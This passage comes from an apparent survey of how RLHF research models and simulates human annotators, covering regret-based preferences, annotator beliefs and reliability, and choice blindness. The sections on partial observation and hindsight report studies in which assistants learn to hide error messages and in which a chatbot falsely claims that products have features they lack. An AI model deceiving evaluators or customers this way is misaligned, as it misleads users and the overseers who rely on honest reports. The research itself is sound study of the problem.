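The regret model predicted these labels with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the recorded answers, so the regret model describes the labels better than partial return does, but still weakly. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because workers could answer "same", and neither model can do better than a coin toss on those answers. More direct support for the regret model comes from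 a separate check, which found that among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects (a correlation of at least 0.3).

The learners showed the same pattern on human labels. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret learner reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial-return learner. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. The researchers had even collected some of the pairs to help the partial-return learner, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

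However, the workers had learned the rewards and driven the van on the same map before they judged any clips. An annotator watching an unfamiliar robot knows far less about what its movements will lead to, and may judge regret less accurately.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge decisions, the success of RLHF with learners that assume partial return is puzzling. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A partial-return learner fits a function whose sum over each clip explains the annotator's choices. When the choices follow regret, that function is the advantage. The learner then passes it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward.

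If the learner has recovered the advantages exactly, this mistake leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In every situation, the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative ones, so an agent that maximises the total always picks a best action. Training also becomes easier, because the agent learns whether an action was good without waiting for its consequences. Across 100 gridworlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 error-free labels than from the true reward.

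The estimates can be too high or too low overall, and comparisons between equally long clips cannot reveal this. If some loop (a path that returns to its starting point) has a positive total, the agent can circle forever to increase its total. If all loops have negative totals, the agent will try to end the episode even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the total of the estimated advantages with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the best loop's total was positive or negative predicted which agent would do better. As a partial remedy, they let clips continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each extra step. This gives the learner a fixed zero point and moves the estimates for the best actions closer to zero.

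Simulations with partial-return labels could therefore underestimate how well training with people works, because the agent has to work out long-term consequences that human labels may already take into account. They could also overestimate it, because they leave out the risk that an agent trained on human labels will go in circles or stop too early.

For language models, the distinction often disappears. The two annotator models agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance, as when an annotator compares two complete answers to a single question. They can differ in a longer conversation, where an answer can be pleasant to read without helping the later turns. Developers usually train chatbots to maximise the score of the next answer and ignore later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but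 correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the effect on later turns.

### Steering people towards a model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model rather than the reverse. They used the delivery game again and taught all participants the rewards, so that only the way people compared clips would change.

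In one experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it but were not told to use the number. In another, participants were taught to calculate one of the two quantities. In a variant of this second experiment, they were taught the calculation in the delivery game and then asked for comparisons in a space game with different rewards. The simplest intervention changed only the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return wording was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret wording was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

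They repeated the question experiment in a game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit, and added a third model, change in expected return. This is the clip's reward plus V* at the end minus V* at the start. It equals regret with the sign reversed when nothing is random, but in this game a lucky exit also raises it.

| Intervention | Target model | Labels moved significantly towards it | Learned rewards improved |
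|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the calculation | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Teaching the calculation | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
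| Changing the question | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | No | Yes |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Regret | No | Mixed |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had nine or ten. The significance tests for the smaller experiments compare individual labels, and labels from the same person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the last column from graphs, without a statistical test.

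When participants learned to calculate partial return, their labels matched the learner's assumption better, but the learned rewards became worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that partial-return labels lack. Labels that closely match the learner's assumption are of limited use if they don't contain enough information to identify the right behaviour.

Regret training probably failed to carry over to the space game because it was tiring. Participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. Regret training also had less room to improve labels, since untrained people's labels already fitted the regret model better than the labels of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

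Wording can also have unintended effects. In the tunnel game, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but it moved labels significantly towards regret.

These results suggest that a task has no single correct human model. A simulated annotator fitted to answers to "Which path do you prefer?" may be a poor substitute for people asked about decision-making. Experimenters need to decide which question and which training the simulated annotator is meant to represent. They can also choose instructions that lead people to answer more like it, though the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* did not always judge by the totals they were shown.

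### Beliefs about what the agent will be able to do

Regret compares each action with perfect play, so it assumes that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that annotators may have a less capable agent in mind. In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that copies the route imperfectly, or drives badly after the clip ends, could go over the edge.

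Their belief-based model keeps the regret formula but replaces the advantage under perfect play with the advantage under the policy the annotator imagines, π_belief:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t^B, a_t^B)\Big]\Big)$$

The discount γ gives later moments less weight. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose labels train the best agent possible from the given clips. If error-free labels are unlimited and the agent is capable of perfect play, the ideal is to assume that the agent plays perfectly, but this may not be ideal for a limited agent.

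They also bound the cost of a wrong belief. If the annotator's estimate of an action's value differs by δ from the estimate under the ideal belief, the expected return J of the trained agent satisfies

$$J \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The misjudgement can make the agent choose an action worth up to δ less than the best one. If the agent repeats this choice at every step, the losses add up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 10δ. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because an agent rarely spends all its time in the one situation the annotator misjudged. The proof assumes clips of a single move, labels without random error and an agent that follows every label. If the annotator overrates one action and underrates another in the same situation, the errors add up and the loss can be larger.

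To test the idea, Dandekar and colleagues simulated a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent made a random move a fixed share of the time, however well it had learned. The simulated annotator assumed a value for this share, which could be wrong. The table gives the trained agent's average return.

| Random moves the annotator assumes | Agent makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
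|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Clumsy agents learned best from the annotator who knew they were clumsy. When the annotator assumed they would act perfectly, they learned to walk close to the cliff and often fell off. But when 10% of an agent's moves were random, an annotator who assumed perfection did clearly better than one with the correct belief. This may be because an annotator who expects later mistakes sees smaller differences between actions, which makes its choices noisier at the same β.

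The human study used videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All participants then compared pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if imitated badly, and the other drove more cautiously.

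After exclusions, each group had 46 people, and the analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they are less cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

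Participants who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, so the video changed their beliefs. It may also have made them think about accidents in general, and we can't tell from the study which influenced their choices. Either way, the same person may label the same pair differently after seeing the agent fail. A simulated annotator that assumes perfect play cannot reproduce this, and one that adds up rewards doesn't represent beliefs about the future.

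Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour while they label. Agents improve during training, so a realistic simulation would also have to update the annotator's belief about the agent.

### When the annotator sees only part of the behaviour

Annotators may also be mistaken about what has already happened. An AI assistant that installs software runs commands in the background, and the person who rates it may see only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who sees an observation of each behaviour, forms a belief about what lies behind it, and compares the expected rewards under that belief:

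$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\mathbb{E}(G \mid o_A) - \mathbb{E}(G \mid o_B)\,]\big)$$

G is the true total reward and o_A is what the annotator sees of behaviour A. In the main example, the assistant can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation has a reward of −5 and leaving the computer untouched has a reward of 0. An empty log could mean either. An annotator who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure will value it at −1, and will value a log with an error message at −5. With β = 1, they will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 98% of the time, although the two are equally bad. An annotator who took every empty log for a hidden failure would be indifferent, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors.

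A learner that assumes a full view will fit these labels with a reward for how good a behaviour looks. More labels only make this reward more precise. Lang and colleagues prove what happens when training maximises it, for cases in which the same behaviour always produces the same observation. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates a policy's behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

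$$J_{\text{looks}} = J_{\text{true}} + E^+ - E^-$$

If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it has a lower true value than the best policy but looks at least as good, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either the annotator overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the annotator underestimates it less. In the second case, which they call overjustification, the agent gives up some true value to make its good work visible. For example, an assistant might clutter its output with long logs to prove that everything went well. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues (both 2024) in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had a partial view or too little time.

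Lang and colleagues show that a learner that knew the annotator's beliefs could correct for them and, in some cases, recover the true reward up to a constant. In other cases, the labels fit very different rewards even when the beliefs are known, and an agent trained on the wrong reward could perform arbitrarily badly. In practice, nobody knows an annotator's beliefs exactly.

### Why a simulator that knows the reward cannot be fooled

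A typical simulated annotator computes its labels from the true reward, so E⁺ and E⁻ are both zero for every policy, and the policy it rates highest is the best one. An agent therefore cannot gain by hiding an error. For example, the robot hand of Christiano and colleagues could not have fooled a program that checked the ball's position.

The agent may still exploit flaws in the learned reward model, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but unlike deception of the annotator, this failure can be corrected with new labels. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the simulated annotator will rate it lower when relabelling, whereas a person who can't see the error will label the behaviour as good again. An experiment with a fully informed annotator could therefore suggest that regular relabelling prevents deception when, with people, it would reward the deception again.

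A gold reward model that both labels the data and scores the result has the same limitation. To detect a policy that learns to look good, a simulation has to score it on the full facts but generate the labels from the annotator's limited view and beliefs.

### Judging before or after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation of this kind, in which a chatbot advises customers in an online shop. The chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of three products, while the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can buy one product or none. The true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest product that has it divided by the price they paid.

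A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary RLHF, it judged them straight after the conversation, when it could only predict, based on what the chatbot had said, whether the purchase would turn out well. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulated the outcome of the purchase, and the simulated customer judged the conversation with this knowledge. Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 comparisons of each kind. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

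| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their needs, yet satisfaction was almost perfect. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. As training continued, satisfaction kept rising while utility fell, which resembles Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves. But here the problem came from the labels, so even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

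Models trained with hindsight admitted when no product was suitable. The effect extended beyond shopping to a hallucination benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much hindsight an annotator needs. If annotators see N steps of consequences, the reward that remains out of sight can shift the comparison by at most

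$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps and about 0.05 with 50. Judging a purchase whose flaws show up at once takes little hindsight, while judging medical or financial advice could take a great deal.

The simulated outcomes need not be perfectly accurate. When the small chatbot model predicted the outcomes, utility under PPO was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that prediction errors do not reward the chatbot for deception, because the predicting model is not given the conversation. That removes the benefit of misleading the customer about a given product. But the chatbot also influences which product the customer buys, so it could still learn to recommend products whose predicted outcomes are too favourable.

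Liang and colleagues then let 200 people shop with two versions of the Llama 3 chatbot, both trained with DPO on simulated labels. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again.

| | Trained on judgements before the outcome | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
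|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Wanted to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a comparison based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The simulation had correctly predicted that a chatbot trained to please a poorly informed customer would mislead real customers. But the participants only tested finished chatbots and spent no money of their own. The study did not test whether people would also provide better training labels after seeing simulated outcomes. They might distrust these outcomes or give them less weight than the language model did.

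## How annotators differ from each other and from themselves

The annotators described so far each follow one fixed rule. Real preference data usually pool the answers of many people, and a learner that fits a single β to the pool treats every dissenting label as noise. Some dissenters are careless or lack the knowledge to judge, while others judge carefully but want something different from the majority. The same person may also answer the same question differently a week later. Each case calls for a different remedy, but it is often impossible to determine from pooled labels which case applies.

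### Identical labels from different populations

Suppose a large group of people compare answers A and B. In one population, everyone picks at random. In another, half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. A Bradley-Terry learner sees the same labels in both cases and concludes that the answers are equally good. The difference appears only when each person answers twice:

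| | Everyone picks at random | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour A | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% |
| One person contradicts themselves | 50% | 0% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can separate these populations. Repeated questions can, because

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \tau/2$$

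Here D_between is how often two people disagree and D_within is how often one person contradicts themselves. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, τ is the variance between people's average answers. It is 0 in the random population and 1 in the divided one. A third population, in which everyone thinks the answers are equally good but has to choose, looks like the random one even when each person is asked repeatedly. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to let people abstain.

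Few datasets can show whether annotators are consistent with themselves, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, lists as a limitation that a 2–1 split could mean either a different standard or a misread post.

### Habits of giving feedback

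People who agree about the goal can still differ in how they give feedback. In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) reviewed 18 robot-learning papers and found that 13 used a simulated teacher, usually one that answered instantly and never made mistakes. They propose five settings that make a simulated teacher more like a person. Their model covers approval or disapproval of single actions rather than comparisons.

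For each action $a_i$, the net feedback $f_i$ is +1 if approvals outnumber disapprovals, −1 if disapprovals outnumber approvals, and 0 if the teacher is silent or the two are equal. With N actions in total, the settings are:

- **Frequency**, the share of actions that receive feedback: $\#(f_i \neq 0)/N$
- **Delay**, the average time between the start of the latest action and the teacher's signal
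- **Accuracy**, the share of actions with correct feedback, meaning approval of the best available action or disapproval of any other: $\#(f_i\ \text{correct})/N$
- **Bias**, where 0.5 is neutral and higher values mean too much approval: $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[\#(f_i = +1)/N - \#(a_i\ \text{best})/N\right]$
- **Strictness**, where the rank $r_i$ runs from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best: $\tfrac12\left[\text{mean}_{f_i=+1}(r_i) + \text{mean}_{f_i=-1}(1 - r_i)\right]$

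Suppose a robot takes ten actions, four of which are the best available. The teacher approves those four and two others, disapproves of two, and ignores two. The teacher's frequency is 0.8, accuracy is 0.6 and bias is 0.6. Ignored actions count against accuracy, so a person with perfect judgement who responds half the time has an accuracy of only 0.5.

The strictness formula is flawed because it can give a strict teacher and a lenient one the same score. Huang, Aronson and Short interpret a value near 1 as very strict. But if five actions are equally common, a teacher who approves only the best one scores 0.81, and so does a teacher who disapproves only of the worst. Using $r_i$ instead of $1 - r_i$ in the second half of the formula would give them scores of 0.69 and 0.31 respectively.

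To see how the settings affect learning, they trained a simulated taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger on a grid. The learner combined Q-learning with TAMER, a method for learning from human approval. They changed one setting at a time and trained five agents for 2,000 episodes at each value. Learning slowed when feedback was less frequent, later or less accurate. As the teacher became more lenient, the taxi did worse and eventually could not learn the task. Bias, which here meant withholding some approvals or disapprovals, significantly harmed learning only when the teacher never disapproved.

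They then obtained the settings from 22 people in two ways. Participants first used a controller to approve or disapprove of a robot arm's movements as it tried to put a cup over a small robot, and the settings were measured from this feedback. Participants then moved sliders until a simulated teacher behaved as they believed they had.

| Setting | Measured from behaviour | Reported with the sliders | Rank correlation |
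|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About half did not respond to every action | 13 chose one signal per action, the lowest value offered | Not tested |
| Delay | Nobody responded instantly | 7 chose 0.01 seconds or less | −0.15 |
| Accuracy | Lower than the perfect teacher's | 8 chose 99% or more | 0.33 |
| Strictness | Mostly 50% to 70% | Clustered near 55% and 75% | −0.01 |
| Bias | 90% were slightly positive | Balanced or positive | 0.63 |

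Only the correlation for bias was statistically significant (p = 0.002). With 22 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation for accuracy, and the flaw in the formula may explain why there was no significant correlation for strictness. Still, many people thought they were faster and more accurate than they were, so an experimenter should measure these settings rather than ask people to estimate their own. Fixed settings also leave out changes of strategy. For example, one participant tolerated failed catches at first and became more critical once the robot had improved.

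### Estimating each annotator's reliability

For preference labels, the simplest way to represent differences in reliability is to give each annotator n their own β:

$$P_n(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_n\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) takes each β as given. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each β together with the rewards, on a scale from 1 (ordinary Bradley-Terry choice) through 0 (random answers) to −1 (a tendency to choose the worse item). *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses a similar signed parameter for robot control. Once a learner has identified an annotator's β as negative, it can learn from the reversed labels. But reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so the learner has to assume that most annotators are reliable.

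*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) assumes that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks at random. Christiano and colleagues made the same assumption in their learner but fixed q at 0.9 for every rater.

The Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, doesn't need rewards. It assumes that each comparison has a correct label and gives each annotator a table with the probability of every answer for every correct label. The table can represent habits such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. Estimation alternates between two steps:

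1. Use the current tables to calculate how probable each possible correct label is for every comparison.
2. Use those probabilities to update each annotator's table.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time can then outvote two who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 to about 5.4 in favour of the more reliable annotator's answer.

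Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this model to choose labels for training language models. They drop comparisons that the model considers ties and weight the others by agreement:

$$\text{weight} = \tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right]$$

H is the entropy of the vote, with more weight given to reliable annotators. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

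They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO won 35.6% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model, after adjustment for answer length. The full method raised this to 38.3%. Removing the weights lowered the win rate to 37.5%, and keeping them but using ordinary vote-based labels lowered it to 35.8%, so most of the gain came from the estimated labels.

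However, the Dawid-Skene model labelled 29% of comparisons as ties, against 12% for the ordinary vote, so the gain may come partly from discarding contested pairs. Dropping pairs that annotators felt unsure about achieved only 36.1%, but Huang, Zong and colleagues did not try dropping the same number of pairs with split votes. The method also helped on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities, so they treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. They think the positions capture real differences between annotators, but a simpler explanation could be that removing contested pairs helps.

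An annotator's reliability can also depend on the subject. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the GLAD model, in which the probability of a correct label is σ(ability × ease). If ability is β and ease is the size of the reward gap, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. GLAD cannot represent an annotator who judges medicine well and programming badly.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore make β a function of the teacher and the pair. They simulated four teachers, each most reliable for one region of behaviour, with β falling off in a bell curve around that region. Agents trained with PEBBLE on a two-legged walking task averaged a reward of 259 when a random teacher answered each question and 890 when the most expert one did. On a pole-balancing task the averages were 396 and 756, but that difference is uncertain because there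 were only five runs each and the standard deviations were above 330. The selection rule used each teacher's true β, which is unknown for real people. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, treat the choice of teacher as part of the learning problem and account for what each teacher costs.

All these reliability models assume that annotators share one standard. If a minority consistently wants the opposite of the majority, the models will estimate a negative β or a high error rate for its members, and the learner will discount or reverse their labels.

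### Annotators who want different things

Such minorities are probably common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse what a standard learner does with such data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the learner's input, including who gave the label. They prove that a Bradley-Terry learner with unlimited labels on random pairs ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. This explains why option B came first in Xing's three-option example, where its average is 64% and A's is 60%.

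How much people care has little effect on Borda count. In one example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most users come from wealthy families and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out raises utility by 1 for 80% of users and lowers it by 10 for each of the others. Average utility falls by 1.2, but 80% of error-free labels favour leaving it out. With Bradley-Terry noise at β = 1, about 58% still do. People may also gain influence by misreporting their preferences, as in an election.

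Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected this mixture without being given this information. Penalising answers with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the predicted distributions have several peaks more often when human raters disagree more.

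These distributions are hard to learn from comparisons because a wider spread can offset the effect of a larger gap between averages, just as a lower β can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two coarse quality labels to distinguish the spread from the gap when the distributions are bell-shaped.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that distributions for single answers also don't show who prefers what. Suppose half of all annotators love answer A and half hate it, and the same is true of answer B. If the same people love both, no annotator prefers one answer to the other, but if those who love A hate B, every annotator does. Each answer has the same score distribution in both cases.

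*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models each annotator's reward as a weighted average of a few shared reward functions. A simulator can use the same idea to create any number of annotators with persistent tastes by drawing a set of weights for each. But the fitting procedure fixes β at 1 for everyone, so it can only account for carelessness as a difference in taste. *PEBS* (2026) makes a smaller change, calibrating one reward model for each rater and pulling the individual estimates towards the group.

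### The same person on another occasion

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If each choice is an independent draw, people who depart from their usual preference 20% of the time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

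Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger test. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the rate of departure from the usual answer ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used a similar design with groups of 30 and 82 people.

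People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult, as a Bradley-Terry annotator would, but their priorities also shifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as more time passed (a correlation of −0.12). People with stable answers relied on fewer features over time, while the least stable group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. For this group, preference models trained on each person's data had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group, and errors usually grew as the training data aged.

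Annotators may come to rely on fewer features because they are tired or because they are working out what matters to them. A learner should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues stress that annotators' choices alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Annotators judge some things far more consistently than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, none changed their rating by more than one point. Ratings by two different people differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of cases. Similarity is easier to judge consistently than value, so a simulator's inconsistency should depend on the question being asked.

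### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 18.6% reversed majority verdicts comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variance of each person's ratings on a topic by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings, rather than using repeated answers. They compared annotators below and above the median on this measure, drawing five at a time and taking a majority vote.

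By this measure, someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 appears less consistent than someone who rates every privacy question 80. The "inconsistent" half, whose ratings were 13 points lower on average, may therefore include people who distinguish carefully between prompts. The appendix also lists 17 reversed verdicts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% figure probably combines the two (28 of 150 prompts), in which case removing the inconsistent annotators reversed about 11% of verdicts.

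Ghafouri and colleagues found more direct evidence in repeated ratings from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. In 44 cases, someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 cases reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion made up on the spot, four a misunderstanding of the task, and one a genuine but unsettled view. These classifications are a matter of interpretation, and a person's score for a greeting may depend on what else they have just read.

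People also rated the same request differently when it was reworded. Across pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This figure covers only three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent. Inattention is a possible cause, but Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which varied more between topics than between people.

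### Choice blindness

In choice-blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps a participant's choice for another option and asks them to explain it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to preference labelling. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. On four of these trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice and asked them to justify it. Workers explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

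Wu concludes that preferences depend on how they are elicited. But the swap came after the choice, so it did not change the recorded label, and the experiment did not test whether people would choose differently if asked again. People who missed the swap did not necessarily adopt the other preference either. The justification described the substituted answer in only 21% of trials, while in 34.5% it described the answer the person had originally chosen and in 35.5% it was too vague to attribute. Some people may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object, and participants could not compare the answers because the page showed only one.

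Wu also told 15 language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other answer. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models still had their original choice and reasons in the conversation, while the people had to rely on memory. When the first reply gave the choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but openly disagreed and urged it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91%.

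Wu tested how much label noise could damage reward models by training them on HH-RLHF with some labels reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the learned signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People are also least consistent on close pairs, but the test is harsher than real indecision because it reverses every close label, as Li and colleagues' uncertainty rule does.

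### Simulating inconsistent annotators

A simulator can combine several of these patterns by giving annotator n, at time t, the following log-odds of choosing A when A comes first:

$$\ell = \beta_n\,[\,r_{n,t}(A) - r_{n,t}(B)\,] + c_n$$

The reward r is now specific to one person at one time, and c is that person's bias towards the first answer. A negative c produces a recency effect, which *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) identifies as a particular problem for binary choices between spoken answers. An annotator with no preference and c = 2 picks the first answer 88% of the time. If asked again with the answers in the same order, they repeat their choice 79% of the time, which can look like a stable preference. If the order is reversed, they choose the same answer only 21% of the time, so tests of consistency should reverse the order.

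A simulation can reproduce drift only if the weights behind r change between sessions, either at random, as in Keswani and colleagues' least stable group, or towards a single feature. Independent noise on each label cannot reproduce drift, because it makes an annotator as consistent after two weeks as after an hour. Simulating the effects of wording and context requires a temporary shift in r that applies to every answer judged under the same conditions, and so does not average out over many labels from one session.

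To simulate memory, a simulator needs a record of past answers. The 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would also fit people with no preferences who remembered and repeated 36% of their earlier answers and guessed the rest. Longer gaps between sessions would help to separate memory from preference, because memories fade. To imitate choice blindness, the simulator must also be able to lose or overwrite its record, and it needs a rule for how a false record affects later choices. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced what they chose next, but nobody has measured this effect for preference labels on chatbot answers.

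## Language models as stand-in annotators

A formula for an annotator's choices reproduces only the habits its designer included. The experimenter can instead show a language model two answers, ask which is better and record the reply as the preference label. Because the model has learned from human writing, it may share human preferences and mistakes that nobody has described. But the experimenter can no longer look up the true reward or set the error rate exactly, since both depend on the model.

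### From a prompt to a preference label

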